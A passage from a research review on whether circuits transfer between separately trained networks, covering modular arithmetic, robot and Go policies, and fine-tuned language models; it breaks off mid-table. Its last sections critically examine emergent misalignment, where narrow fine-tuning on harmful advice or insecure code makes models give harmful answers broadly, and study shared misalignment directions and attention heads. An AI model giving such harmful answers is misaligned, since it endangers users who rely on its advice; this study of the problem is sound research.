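A similar dispute arose over modular addition itself. In 2023, Zhong and colleagues described two circuits, which they called the clock and the pizza. A clock adds the two angles and produces the point on the circle for a + b. A pizza adds the two points as vectors, which gives

2cos(πf(a − b)/n) · (cos(πf(a + b)/n), sin(πf(a + b)/n)).

The direction of this vector depends on the sum a + b, but its length depends on the difference a − b. When the two points are nearly opposite, the vector almost vanishes and the network has to rely on its other frequencies. Zhong and colleagues linked the clock to transformers with ordinary learned attention and the pizza to transformers with fixed, uniform attention. This looked like a counterexample to universality, since networks trained on identical data appeared to use different algorithms.

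McCracken and colleagues accept that the circuits can differ but argue that both carry out the same, more abstract algorithm. It resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. If c leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13, the only possibility below 91 is 10. A frequency that doesn't divide n gives no exact remainder, but it narrows the answer to a set of nearby points on its circle, called an *approximate coset*. Several frequencies together leave only one plausible answer. The researchers tested this by fitting simple waves to the neurons of networks with one to four layers, then replacing the neurons with those waves. Accuracy stayed at 100% across a wide range of training settings, though the later layers of transformers also needed waves in a + b.

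Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and argue that the clock does not arise in practice. They studied trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, grouping the neurons by frequency and analyzing each group as a whole. In both the supposed clock and the supposed pizza, two dimensions explained more than 99% of the variance in a group, and the points formed the disc that vector addition predicts. Whether researchers judged these networks to be different or the same therefore depended on what they measured.

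In networks that receive the two embeddings side by side rather than added together, each group needed four dimensions and formed a torus (the surface of a ring doughnut) instead of a disc. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues count both shapes as one family because adding the two points turns the torus into the disc. But a torus has holes and a disc doesn't, so the two shapes would be different under a stricter definition. The same two researchers led both 2025 papers, so the unified account still lacks independent support.

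| Description of the computation | Do separately trained networks share it? |
|---|---|
| Uses frequencies 17, 21 and 26 | Rarely, even with the same architecture |
| Adds two points on a circle as vectors | In the attention networks, but not in those that keep the points separate |
| Combines several partial clues about the answer | In all the architectures McCracken and colleagues tested |
| Outputs a + b modulo 59 | In every network that solves the task |

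The last row is just behavioural transfer. Descriptions further down the table apply to more networks but predict less about what an intervention will do. Someone who knows the frequencies knows which directions to ablate, whereas someone who knows only that the network combines clues can predict little more than that losing one will shrink the margin. McCracken and colleagues conjecture that their description extends to all groups and cite the coset circuits as support, but they tested only modular addition.

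### Equivalence without naming the algorithm

Sun and Toneva try to avoid having to choose a description. Here, an interpretation is a short algorithm that explains a model's decisions, and an implementation is a network that carries it out. They call two interpretations equivalent if and only if all of their possible implementations are equivalent. "Add angles on circles" can be implemented with any set of frequencies, and so can a reworded version of the instruction, so the two count as one interpretation.

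Nobody can list all the implementations, so in practice the test uses samples. Sun and Toneva perturb each model in ways that should leave its algorithm unchanged, collect the resulting internal representations, and check whether the two collections can be told apart. If they can't, Sun and Toneva treat the models as sharing an interpretation, without having to write it down. With this test, they distinguished sorting from counting in their hand-built transformers, and GPT-2 from Pythia. They also used it to compare tasks and found that some of GPT-2's next-word predictions align with the simpler task of labelling parts of speech.

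Choosing which perturbations to test raises the same problem as choosing a description. Small changes to a network that uses frequency 17 will not produce one that uses frequency 21, so the two would probably count as different under a test limited to small changes. They might count as the same if the perturbations included renaming the numbers. Sun and Toneva prove guarantees that connect representations, circuits and interpretations, but a researcher still has to decide which changes preserve the algorithm.

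### Recombining the weights of two runs

Truong intervened on the weights to find out what determines which frequencies a network ends up with. The networks *grok*, meaning they memorise their training examples long before they can solve new ones. Before the networks had generalised, Truong took pairs trained from different seeds, wrote each network's full weight vector as a length times a direction, θ = ru, and combined the length from one with the direction from the other. Truong then trained the combined network further and checked which of the two originals it resembled.

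This direction lies in weight space, where each axis is one weight of the network. It is unrelated to the obstacle direction v, which lies in activation space. A direction in weight space specifies the entire network except for the overall scale of its weights.

In all 40 recombinations, the final circuit followed the network that supplied the direction. In 20, the recipient kept its own direction, took the donor's length, and developed its usual circuit. In the other 20, it kept its own length, took the donor's direction, and developed the donor's circuit. Truong measured which network the final circuit followed with a *lean*, the final network's spectral similarity to the donor minus its spectral similarity to the recipient.

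| Average lean | Addition | Multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient's direction, donor's length | −0.719 | −0.719 |
| Donor's direction, recipient's length | 0.478 | 0.725 |
| Random direction at the same angle from the recipient's | −0.031 | −0.051 |

The random directions show that moving the recipient by the same angle isn't enough to produce the donor's circuit. But a network with the donor's direction and the recipient's length is the donor with every weight multiplied by the same number. The recipient contributes only its length, so the result is less surprising than the word "transplant" suggests. The experiment shows that a network's eventual frequencies are largely settled before it generalises and that rescaling its weights doesn't change them, but it doesn't show that one network can take over another's circuit.

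Blends of the two directions come closer to testing that. As Truong moved gradually from the recipient's direction to the donor's, the final circuit switched abruptly instead of mixing. For addition, recipients with large weights switched 24% to 30% of the way across, while those with small weights switched at 64% to 89%. Truong concludes that large weights make a circuit easier to overwrite. However, weights shrink as these networks approach generalisation, and Truong chose pairs whose weights differed greatly in size. A recipient with large weights therefore probably had a donor that was further along in training, so the results may reflect how developed each circuit was rather than the size of the weights. In all of these tests, "circuit" means the spectrum of the embeddings, which Truong acknowledges is only a proxy.

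Exchanging a single group of layers is closer to a true transplant. Truong did this in three pairs per task and found that the attention, feed-forward and output layers each influenced the final circuit on their own, but that combining groups weakened the effect. Truong treats these results as only suggestive.

### Carrying a circuit to another model

Nobody can yet read a large language model's full algorithm from its weights, so researchers test whether a circuit found in one model helps them find a circuit in another. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* describes a method that transfers importance scores instead of activations. The method scores each of the 528 components (attention heads and feed-forward blocks) in the 1-billion-parameter Llama-3 model by how much it matters to a task. A learned matrix then converts these scores into scores for the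 700 components of the 3-billion-parameter model.

The researchers trained the matrix by patching within the larger model. They ran the model on a normal prompt and on a corrupted one that lacked the relevant information, then restored each component towards its normal activity in proportion to its predicted score. They trained the matrix to recover the normal output while restoring few components. To evaluate circuits, they plotted the share of task performance recovered at different circuit sizes and measured the area under the curve. This area would be about 1 if even tiny circuits recovered all of the performance.

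On tasks left out of the matrix's training, the transferred circuits averaged 0.44 over six tasks. Circuits found directly in the larger model averaged 0.38, and an untrained matrix gave 0.25. Shuffling the smaller model's scores before converting them reduced the average to 0.30, so the result depended on which components were important in the smaller model.

Beating the direct method is weaker evidence for transfer than it seems, because the direct method did poorly on this model. It scored 0.25 on subtraction, no better than the untrained matrix. On a multiple-choice task where the direct method worked well, transfer scored far lower.

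| Multiple-choice task | Best transferred circuit | Circuit found directly |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, 1 to 3 billion parameters | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Llama-3, 1 to 8 billion | 0.51 | 1.02 |
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5 to 1.5 billion | 0.30 | 1.07 |

A high score means only that the selected components are enough to restore the larger model's behaviour. Each component may still do something different from its counterpart in the smaller model, because the matrix can spread one component's score over many others.

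Thasarathan, Kowal and colleagues compared features instead of whole components in *Cross-Model Circuit Discovery*. For pairs of large vision models, they trained a shared dictionary of sparse features across several layers of both, then found the features each model needs to recognise a class such as "rabbit". A few hundred features found in both models' circuits achieved 89% to 98% of the full circuits' accuracy. These percentages are relative to circuits built from the same dictionary, not to the original models. Training one dictionary on both models may also favour features that fit both.

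Hundreds of other features existed in both models but belonged to only one model's circuit, so two networks can share a feature without using it for the same purpose. Thasarathan and colleagues also moved a class from one model to another without training the receiving model. This is closer to cross-network patching. It is stronger evidence of shared function than overlapping feature lists, because the imported parts have to work in the receiving model.

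### Matched neurons, failed transplants

The fly compass models described earlier show the opposite problem. They solve the task in the same way, but their trained parameters don't transfer. The networks in *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* learned to remember a heading, and most stored it as a bump of activity on a ring of neurons. Silencing the same type of inhibitory neuron raised the error in all 31 networks tested and destroyed the ring in 26, so this ablation gave similar results across flies.

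Of 108 transplants between flies, 101 had errors above 80 degrees, the failure threshold the researchers had set in advance. Poor matching of neurons is an unlikely cause. In the two flies with independent anatomical labels, the maps placed every neuron of the main compass types in the right region. The same procedure also preserved a network's performance when used to map the network onto its own wiring.

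The networks failed because holding a heading without further input requires very precise weights, so that activity neither grows nor fades as it circulates. Changing all the weights in a network by 1% raised its error from about 1 degree to between 10 and 28 degrees. Networks even failed on a second reconstruction of their own fly's wiring that included some weak connections missing from the first.

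The researchers also trained sturdier networks by adding noise, moved them to new wiring, and then refitted about 30 numbers, one for each cell type. This reduced the median error from 45 to 8 degrees when both versions of the wiring came from the same fly and differed only in which connections had been filtered out. When the wiring came from different flies, the error fell only from 88 to 57 degrees.

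A failed transplant is weak evidence that two networks work differently, unless the source network still works after small changes to its own weights. Scaling them all by 1% is a quick way to check. If that alone breaks the network, its weights would probably fail in any other network, even one with the same mechanism.

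## What transfers between control policies trained by reinforcement learning?

In reinforcement learning, a policy tries actions, receives rewards, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that led to high rewards. Its actions also determine what it observes next. Two image classifiers trained with different seeds can be tested on the same photographs, but a robot that goes left around boxes sees different views of the room from one that goes right.

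### Comparing policies that see different things

Suppose the obstacle neurons in policy A are active 10% of the time, while their presumed counterparts in policy B are active only 2% of the time. The two policies may detect obstacles differently, or B may stay farther from them. Running both policies on the same recorded observations distinguishes these explanations.

The recordings should come from both policies. If they came only from A, they might include situations absent from B's training, and B's activity in those situations would reveal little about how it normally works. Jhunjhunwala, Goldfeder and Lipson (2026), in *Evidence of an Emergent "Self" in Continual Robot Learning*, therefore pooled the observations from one successful episode of each policy being compared, drew a fixed sample from them, and fed that sample to every policy.

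Tests on recorded observations can't show how a policy's actions affect what it observes next. A small difference in one action changes the next observation, which changes the next action. If each step multiplies the gap between two robots' paths by 1.05, a gap of 1 millimetre grows to about 13 centimetres in 100 steps, whereas with a factor of 0.95 it practically disappears. The same internal mismatch can therefore be harmless in one task and cause failure in another.

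An experiment in *Arnold* shows how much a policy's performance can depend on the situations it trains on. Two versions of a transformer policy, with the same architecture and training settings, learned 14 muscle-control tasks by imitating expert policies. One version trained on situations the experts had reached, while the other trained on situations it reached itself, with the experts supplying the right action each time. On finger-reaching tasks, the first version spent 98% as much time on target as the experts did, and the second spent 100.5%. On a task that required walking to a point, where a small error can end in a fall, the figures were 7% and 91%.

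### Muscle control

*Arnold* also compares control subspaces across policies and tasks, using 11 tasks for a simulated hand with 39 muscles. In five tasks the hand points a finger or thumb at a target, in two it turns a pen or a die, and in four it rotates a pair of balls in its palm. For each policy and task, the control subspace is spanned by the few directions along which muscle activity varied most. The muscles are the same in every policy, so the researchers could compare the subspaces without an alignment map.

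The subspaces were compared in two ways. The *principal angle difference* measures the angles between them, and reaches 90 degrees when they are orthogonal. The *projected variance difference* measures how well one condition's subspace explains the variation in muscle activity in another.

The angle between two policies' main directions of muscle activity can exaggerate how much the policies differ, so it is useful to also measure how much of one policy's variance the other's main direction explains. Suppose the first policy's muscle activity has a variance of 9 along its main direction and 1 along the perpendicular one, so its main direction explains 90% of the variance. If the second policy's main direction is 60 degrees away, it explains only 30% of the first policy's variance, a drop of 60 percentage points. If the first policy's variances were instead 5.1 and 4.9, the same angle would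 reduce the explained variance by only 1.5 points, because the activity varies almost equally in both directions.

The subspaces differed far more between tasks than between policies on both measures. This held for separate copies of the multi-task policy, for the multi-task policy and the experts it had imitated, for versions trained on one task or on many, and for networks of different sizes. The comparisons are descriptive and include no significance test.

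The researchers then tested whether the subspaces were enough to control the hand. Before the muscle commands reached the muscles, they removed every part outside a chosen subspace, then measured how well the hand did its task. For many tasks, a few directions were enough when they came from that task's own muscle activity, but the hand needed many more when they came from all the tasks combined. Some directions that explained very little of the variance were essential for good performance, so two policies could share the directions that explain the most variance and still differ in one they need to perform well.

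The copies may agree partly because they inherited muscle patterns from the same experts instead of arriving at them independently. Comparing a copy with an expert has the same weakness. One version of the network was trained without imitation, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. It reached 83% of the experts' performance on the finger-reaching tasks, so a fairer test could compare the subspaces of PPO policies trained from different seeds on those tasks.

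Also, these are subspaces of muscle output, and the mechanics of a hand restrict which muscle patterns can turn a die, whatever network produces them. Agreement in muscle output therefore falls between behavioural transfer and subspace transfer as defined earlier, and the hidden layers could still be quite different.

Policies that share a subspace can still produce different movements. Shuffling the order of the muscle commands would leave the subspace unchanged but ruin the movement. The multi-task policy moved more smoothly than the experts on three of four measures, although its subspaces were similar to theirs.

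### Neurons that persist through retraining

Jhunjhunwala and colleagues studied single neurons. They trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk, then to turn on the spot (which they call wiggling), then to hop, and repeated this cycle. Its policy had two hidden layers of 150 neurons. At each switch, the robot kept its policy weights and only the reward changed. For comparison, they trained other robots on a single behaviour for the same number of phases.

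They matched neurons between successive policies in four steps.

1. They fed both policies the shared sample of observations and recorded each neuron's activity.
2. They used the Hungarian algorithm to pair neurons with similar activity. A chain of such pairs across several policies is a *neuron family*.
3. Within each policy, they grouped neurons whose activity had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, positive or negative, along with any neurons linked to them through other such pairs.
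4. They gave each family a *persistence score*, the average of two similarities between policies. One compares the neuron's own activity, and the other compares its pattern of similarity to the rest of the layer.

In the robots that switched between behaviours, the largest group of neurons was also the most persistent. Across ten seeds, its persistence score averaged 16.9 percentage points higher than that of the remaining neurons. The group contained about 80 neurons in the first layer and 30 in the second. In robots that only walked, the largest group stayed small and its score was much closer to that of the other neurons. The same pattern appeared in a six-legged robot and a robot arm.

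Jhunjhunwala and colleagues call the persistent group a "self" because the body is what all the behaviours have in common, but they don't claim the robot is conscious. Two of their experiments are relevant to transfer because they test whether the group does anything useful. When they froze the weights into some of the group's neurons while the robot learned a new behaviour, it did better than when they froze the weights into the same number of neurons outside the group. Resetting neurons in the group also did more harm than resetting neurons outside it. These differences appeared in 92.7% and 91.3% of resamples of the matched pairs of runs, respectively, and the support was stronger after correcting for different reward scales.

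However, these policies were trained in succession, so the results can't show that separately trained policies share neurons. Each policy started from the previous one's weights, so a high persistence score means that training largely preserved a neuron's role. The ten seeds show that a persistent group forms reliably, but neurons were matched within each sequence of policies, not between seeds.

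The score may also favour large groups. If 80 neurons have nearly the same activity, the matching algorithm can pair each of them with almost any of the others and still get a high similarity. A neuron with unusual activity has only one good partner, and its score drops if that partner changes. Some of the 16.9 points could therefore reflect how redundant the group is. Scoring random pairings within each group would test this. If they scored almost as high as the fitted pairings, the score would show that the group persists, but not that its individual neurons do.

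Jhunjhunwala and colleagues have published checkpoints from their runs, which should make a matched ablation across seeds fairly easy. The policy in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* would also be good for testing transfer. It has eleven channels that track the goal's location, and changing their activity partly controls where the agent goes. One could train a second policy from a new seed, run both networks on the same mazes, find the second network's best-matching channels, and make the same changes there. If the second agent then headed for the chosen location, the matched channels would have the same function. If it didn't, but changing activity along a fitted direction across many channels did steer it there, the two policies would share a subspace but not individual channels.

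### Joining one policy's encoder to another's controller

Stitching gives more direct evidence of function because the combined policy has to act. In a policy that works from images, the *encoder* turns pixels into a list of numbers, and the *controller* turns those numbers into an action.

In *R3L*, Ricciardi, Maiorca and colleagues (2024) made encoders compatible by changing what the encoders pass to the controller. They described each new image by the cosine similarity between its encoding and those of a set of reference images, called anchors. With three anchors showing a straight road, a left bend and a right bend, a gentle left bend might become the list 0.7, 0.8 and 0.2. Rotating the encoder's space changes none of these cosines, so two encoders that differ by a rotation give the controller identical lists. However, the controller must learn from these lists from the start, so existing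 policies need retraining.

A later paper, *Mapping representations in Reinforcement Learning via Semantic Alignment for Zero-Shot Stitching* (Ricciardi, Maiorca and colleagues, 2025), avoids the retraining. Its method, SAPS, fits an affine map from the encoder output of one trained policy to that of another. Fitting the map requires pairs of matching observations, which are hard to get when each policy follows a different route. The researchers created these pairs either by recolouring images or by replaying one sequence of actions in both versions of the environment with the same random seed.

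They tested both methods on CarRacing, a game that gives the policy an overhead view of a car and awards points for progress around a track. The scores below are for encoders and controllers trained with the same grass colour and driving task.

| Encoder and controller | Average score |
|---|---|
| Trained together | 829 ± 54 |
| From different seeds, joined directly | 175 ± 304 |
| From different seeds, trained on similarities to anchors (R3L) | 781 ± 108 |
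| From different seeds, joined by a fitted map (SAPS) | 822 ± 62 |

The combined policies mostly failed without alignment, but with the fitted map they drove almost as well as policies whose parts had trained together. This is stronger evidence of transfer than a good reconstruction of activity, because the combined policies had to complete new tracks using their own actions. The researchers also fitted the map only to reproduce activations, so it could not have learned to drive.

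The fitted map worked across larger differences too. An encoder trained on green grass scored 829 with a controller trained on blue grass, and 846 with a controller whose action numbers had been shuffled. An encoder trained on a more distant camera view scored 714 with a green-grass controller, compared with 872 for a policy trained on that view from start to finish.

Training on varied images did not remove the need for alignment. Ricciardi and colleagues also trained policies whose grass changed colour from episode to episode. Intact, these policies scored 839 on green grass, but they scored −67 when the researchers joined the encoder of one to the controller of another. Each policy had learned to handle several colours, but it represented images in its own coordinate system.

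R3L did much worse on a task that required the car to drive slowly, where a green-grass encoder stitched to a slow-driving controller scored 268. Part of the problem arose before stitching, because intact policies trained with R3L averaged 624 on this task, compared with 996 for ordinary policies. SAPS, which starts from ordinary policies, reached 764, though its results varied widely.

On LunarLander, in which the policy has to land a spacecraft on a platform, the fitted map was far less successful. Policies trained as a whole averaged 221 points, while policies joined from parts trained with different seeds averaged 19 with the map and −413 without it. After alignment, matching images in the two games had average cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.99. These values are weaker evidence of a good fit than they appear. A cosine of 0.92 still leaves an angle of 23 degrees, and if all activations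 share a large average, even a map that always returned this average would score well on cosine similarity.

Ricciardi and colleagues suspect that landing is so sensitive that a slight misalignment sends the craft off course. This fits with how errors grow or shrink over time, since a car that drifts can often steer back, whereas a lander may crash first. They did not test this explanation, but one could do so by adding errors the size of the misalignment to the encoder output of an intact lander. If it also crashed, the poor score would reflect the task more than any difference between the two policies.

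The CarRacing result, like any successful stitching, shows only that one policy's controller can use the output of another policy's encoder. To show that a particular circuit transfers, researchers would need to intervene more narrowly, for example by changing only the signal for a left bend in one policy's encoder and checking whether the other policy's controller steers accordingly.

### Matching concepts between Go agents

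Pravetz (2026), in *Prism*, claims to transfer something closer to strategy. Pravetz trained three agents to play Go on a 7×7 board. One used PPO, and another used deep Q-learning (DQN), which predicts the future reward of each possible action. The third imitated GnuGo, an open-source Go program. Each agent's encoder turned a board into 128 numbers.

Pravetz divided each encoder's outputs into 64 clusters, called concepts, and for each agent trained a new policy whose only input was the number of the current cluster. To transfer a policy, Pravetz paired the source's clusters with the target's by running the Hungarian algorithm on the cosine similarities between cluster centres. The target's encoder then assigned each board to a cluster, and the source's policy chose the move for the paired cluster.

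Transfer from PPO to DQN won 69.5% of games against GnuGo, and transfer from the imitator to DQN won 76.4%, compared with 3.5% for a random player. The other four pairs won between 0% and 49.8%. Pravetz attributes the two successes to strong source policies and considers the clusters causally validated, because assigning a board to a different cluster changed the chosen move in 69.4% of 2,500 trials. That result is to be expected, since the policy's only input is the cluster number. It shows that the clusters matter within one agent, not that they correspond between agents.

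The comparison of matching methods casts more doubt on the claim. These results are for transfer from PPO to DQN and come from a smaller run, with five seeds of 50 games each.

| How the source's clusters were assigned to the target's | Games won |
|---|---|
| Highest total similarity | 68.8% ± 4.7% |
| At random, one to one | 48.4% ± 33.7% |
| By cluster number, 1 to 1, 2 to 2 and so on | 9.2% ± 3.0% |
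| Each to its nearest cluster, which was the same one for all | 97.2% ± 1.6% |

Cluster numbers are arbitrary, so pairing clusters by number is another random pairing. Pravetz treats the 9.2% win rate from this pairing as the result without alignment. Win rates across the random pairings ranged from 0% to 96%, and both 9.2% and 68.8% fall well within that range. The difference between the fitted and random pairings was not statistically significant (p = 0.29).

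The narrow error margins show that one pairing's win rate was measured precisely, but they give very little evidence about whether the method finds good pairings. The clustering used a fixed seed and the matching algorithm always gives the same answer for the same clusters, so repeated runs appear to vary the games but not the pairing. With 100 games per run and a true win rate of 70%, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 4.6 points, more than the 3.2 reported in the main experiment.

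The matching might also be expected to fail because the encoders started from different random weights, so their coordinates aren't comparable. Pravetz compares cluster centres directly because all the encoders produce lists of the same length. The similarity scores of the matched clusters were only 0.021 and 0.045 for the two successful transfers, and across pairs these scores did not predict how well transfer worked. For one pair of agents, the score was the same in both directions, but the win rate was 76.4% in one direction and 38.7% in the other.

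The last row of the table shows that a policy can win here without strategy. When all the source's clusters were mapped to a single target cluster, the policy played the same action in every position and won 97.2% of its games. Pravetz acknowledges that this is a constant-action policy that happens to work on a small board. The imitator's encoder had a similar flaw. It put every position from actual play into one cluster, and the policy trained on that cluster still won 98%. The imitator's successful transfer to DQN is therefore especially puzzling, because a policy that had seen only one cluster could have learned almost nothing about the other 63.

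The transferred policy may still be a useful starting point for training. With further training, the policy transferred from PPO reached a 60% win rate within 50,000 steps, while a policy that started from random weights had reached only 27% after 400,000. That comparison used one seed and did not include a policy with randomly paired clusters, so it can't show that matching the clusters caused the difference.

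A better method would show both encoders the same few thousand board positions and pair the clusters with the most positions in common, instead of matching clusters by their coordinates. An opponent that punishes constant play would make the win rate more informative. Until someone runs such a test, the 70% and 76% figures are weak evidence that concepts transfer between separately trained agents.

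### Why trained policies diverge

The collapse of the imitator's encoder shows that agents with the same architecture, trained on the same game, can develop very different internal distinctions. The three agents differed in training method, amount of training and seed, so we can't tell from this study which of these caused the difference.

The training method probably affects whether circuits transfer. Suppose the robot is in an empty corridor, either 2 metres or 20 metres from its goal. The right action is the same in both places, so a network that only has to choose actions can treat them alike. A network trained by DQN has to predict a different future reward for each place, so it must distinguish them. Many PPO agents also predict future reward, often with the same encoder they use to choose actions, which would reduce this difference between the methods.

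The sequence of tasks can also matter. The four-legged robots had identical bodies and networks, but only those that kept switching between behaviours developed a large persistent group of neurons. A researcher looking for that group in a robot trained only to walk would probably not find it, even though both kinds of robot could walk.

A policy's early habits could add to such differences. If one robot turns left more often at the start of training, it will collect more experience of passing boxes on that side and may get better at it, which makes left turns more rewarding. A robot trained from another seed could come to favor the right. Researchers can separate this effect from that of the initial weights by training two policies with different starting weights on the same recorded experience. If their circuits still differed as much as before, the experience each robot collected would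 not be the main cause.

### Agents that learn together

When several agents learn together, each one's actions shape what the others learn. Suppose two robots often meet in a narrow corridor. They avoid a crash if both move to their own right or both move to their own left. Training them as a pair will settle on one of these conventions, but the reward favours neither. If each convention is equally likely to emerge from a given seed, robots that never crash with their training partners will crash with about half of the partners from other seeds.

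Researchers call pairing separately trained agents *cross-play*, in contrast to *self-play*, where agents are paired with the partners they trained with. Poor cross-play results show that behaviour did not transfer, but the agents' circuits may still be related. For example, two robots may detect each other in exactly the same way and differ only in the sign of one connection from the detector to the steering.

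Good results in cross-play are just as ambiguous. If the corridor has a painted lane and the reward penalises leaving it, every pair should learn to keep to the same side, and robots from different pairs should pass each other safely. They could do so because of the lane even if one robot's network detects the oncoming robot and the other's only follows the line.

### Similar activity in different animals

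Neuroscientists face a similar problem when they compare animals, because no neuron in one monkey's motor cortex has a known counterpart in another's. But when researchers reduce the activity of many neurons to a few combined signals and align those signals linearly between animals making similar movements, the signals follow similar courses over time. This is close to subspace transfer after alignment, and it doesn't depend on matching individual neurons.

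Muscles are easier to compare because the same muscle can be identified in each body. *Arnold* compares the timing of nine leg muscles in its simulated policies with recordings of nine people walking on a treadmill. The multi-task policy resembled the human recordings more closely than a specialist walking policy did, although it wasn't trained to match them. It still resembled the human recordings less than they resembled one another.

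Shared timing doesn't show that people and policies use the same control circuits, because similar legs and similar steps limit which muscle patterns will work. In a simulated hand, researchers can remove all muscle activity outside a few directions and see whether the hand can still turn a die. With current techniques, they can't selectively switch off a whole pattern of muscle coordination in a living animal.

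## What transfers between policies fine-tuned from the same language model?

Developers usually fine-tune a pretrained language model for each use rather than train one from scratch. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples or with rewards. Two models fine-tuned from the same base start with identical weights, and their coordinates usually stay aligned, as Sweeney's matching showed. Researchers can therefore compare their neurons and directions without the alignment map that networks from different seeds require.

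Sharing a base model makes matching circuits easier to find but harder to interpret. Suppose a company fine-tunes one copy of the obstacle-avoiding robot policy to deliver parcels and another to mop floors. Neurons 12, 30 and 41 still detect obstacles in both copies, but only because both copies inherited them from the original policy. To find out whether two fine-tuning runs arrive at the same circuit, a researcher has to compare what each run changed from the base.

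### Measuring the change from the base

*SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (Chen, Le and colleagues, 2026) applied a single sparse autoencoder, trained on the base model Qwen3-1.7B, to the base and several fine-tuned versions. On 500 texts, the paper multiplied feature strengths in layer 14 by those in layer 22 and listed the 10,000 pairs with the largest average products. In a version trained by reinforcement learning, a few layer 22 features dominated the list. The base was just as concentrated, with the top 1% of its active layer 22 features receiving 42.7% of the total. A researcher who examined only the reinforcement-learning version might therefore have wrongly credited the training with this pattern.

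Repeating the same fine-tuning with a new seed also changes the list, so subtracting the base isn't enough. Chen and colleagues compared the two kinds of change, measuring the distance between lists as 1 minus their Jaccard overlap.

| Type of fine-tuning | Distance from the base | Distance between reruns |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, imitating example answers | 0.057 to 0.062 | 0.034 to 0.038 |
| DPO, using pairs of better and worse answers (29 steps) | 0.032 to 0.036 | 0.030 to 0.033 |
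| GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm | 0.034 to 0.039 | 0.035 to 0.039 |

Only supervised fine-tuning moved the list clearly further from the base than the reruns were from each other. Light GRPO training improved the model at its task but changed the list no more than it varied between runs. Chen and colleagues treat this as a failure to detect a change, not as evidence that there was none. The GRPO runs also differed in length, and one used a different reward, which may have increased the variation.

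The distances imply that about 70% of the changes one supervised run made to the list also occurred in another. The figure would be 50% even if the base were just one more random rerun, so 70% is weaker agreement than it seems. A pair of features that only the base has on its list counts as a loss in every fine-tuned version, which makes the versions seem to have changed in the same way.

### A common direction for misalignment?

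Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as insecure code or bad medical advice, can make it behave badly on unrelated questions. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. In 2025, Soligo, Turner and colleagues argued in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* that models fine-tuned on different harmful datasets develop nearly the same misalignment direction. They computed each model's direction as the difference between its average activations on misaligned and aligned responses, and the directions from different models mostly had cosine similarities above 0.8.

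Some of that agreement could come from the shared base model. It was trained on both sound and harmful advice, so its activations probably differ between the two. If fine-tuning changed this difference only slightly, every fine-tuned copy would give a similar direction. Computing the direction in the base model too would show how much of the agreement fine-tuning added.

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested the claim on more varied data. They rewrote some of the datasets as code while keeping the content, for example by turning a question about favourite music into a request for a function that returns the assistant's favourite music. The cosines below are averages across layers, and each row compares two models fine-tuned from the same base.

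| Training data of the two models | Cosine |
|---|---|
| Bad medical advice and odd aesthetic tastes | 0.80 |
| Bad medical advice and risky financial advice | 0.77 |
| Bad medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Risky financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Bad medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Bad medical advice and odd aesthetic tastes as code | −0.12 |

The format of the data seems to matter more than its topic. Models trained on ordinary conversations about medical advice or taste in music had similar directions, though the topics have little in common. Part of the drop in cosine similarity for code may be noise, since changing the format also roughly halved the rate of misaligned answers on average, and a weaker effect makes a direction harder to estimate. Estimating each direction twice, from separate halves of the responses, would show how high the cosines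 could be given that noise.

Li and colleagues also removed directions from a model trained on bad medical advice, which gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own direction reduced the rate to 1.30%, while removing the insecure-code model's direction raised it to 15.28%. The two directions are therefore not interchangeable. They are nearly perpendicular, so removing one leaves the other almost intact. The ablation may have raised the rate by damaging something else, such as whatever normally keeps the model from giving harmful answers, so the rise doesn't mean that the insecure-code direction works in reverse in the medical model. Removing random directions would show how easily such damage occurs.

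Li and colleagues propose that how the base model represents the training data determines where misalignment spreads. For 822 test prompts, they measured the distance in the base model's activation space between each prompt and the average training example. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to the training data drew more harmful responses, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. They first averaged the responses in groups of up to 20 prompts, and this probably makes the correlation stronger than it would be for single prompts. Harmful medical, financial and sports advice occupy similar positions on this measure, which would explain why models trained on them have similar directions.

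### Three shared attention heads

*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, a study from October 2026, used those three kinds of advice to test whether the models also share components. The researchers fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. They estimated a misalignment direction in each copy from 50 prompts, each with a harmful and a harmless response. They then copied the output of one attention head at a time from the fine-tuned model into the base model, and measured how far this moved the base model's layer 23 activity in that direction. A head with the same output in both models scores zero, so the measure excludes what the base model already does.

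Head 3 in layer 18 and heads 1 and 4 in layer 21 were among the top five in all three models. All the top heads came from six layers containing 96 heads. Three random lists of five from those 96 would have only about 0.01 heads in common on average, so the agreement isn't chance. But part of it may be inherited from the base model. If these heads already wrote strongly along the direction there, even a small change to them would score highly in every copy. All three runs also used the same optimiser seed. If that seed also set the initial values of the add-on matrices, the copies started from the same random values.

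The heads affect behaviour. Replacing the outputs of each model's top five heads with the base model's reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 38.9% to 22.9% in the medical model, from 50.7% to 12.5% in the financial model and from 41.7% to 11.1% in the sports model. Replacing the outputs of random heads from the same layers gave average rates of 33.5%, 55.3% and 42.6%, respectively. The answers stayed coherent. These rates come from only nine prompts, with 16 answers to each.

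The researchers tested whether the three shared heads have the same effect in each fine-tuned model by transplanting the heads' outputs from one model into another. They used fixed responses and scored each model's preference as the average log-probability per token of the harmful response minus that of the harmless one. They first replaced the outputs of the target's three heads with the base model's, then with the donor's, and measured how much of the lost preference the donor's outputs restored. All six transplants between different models moved the preference in the expected direction. A recovery ratio of 1 means that the donor's heads had as much effect as the target's own. The average ratio ranged from 0.59, for medical heads in the financial model, to 1.19, for sports heads in the medical model.

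In absolute terms, the effects were small. The table gives the average change in preference relative to the base's heads.

| Source of the three heads | In the medical model | In the financial model | In the sports model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical model | 0.057 | 0.070 | 0.081 |
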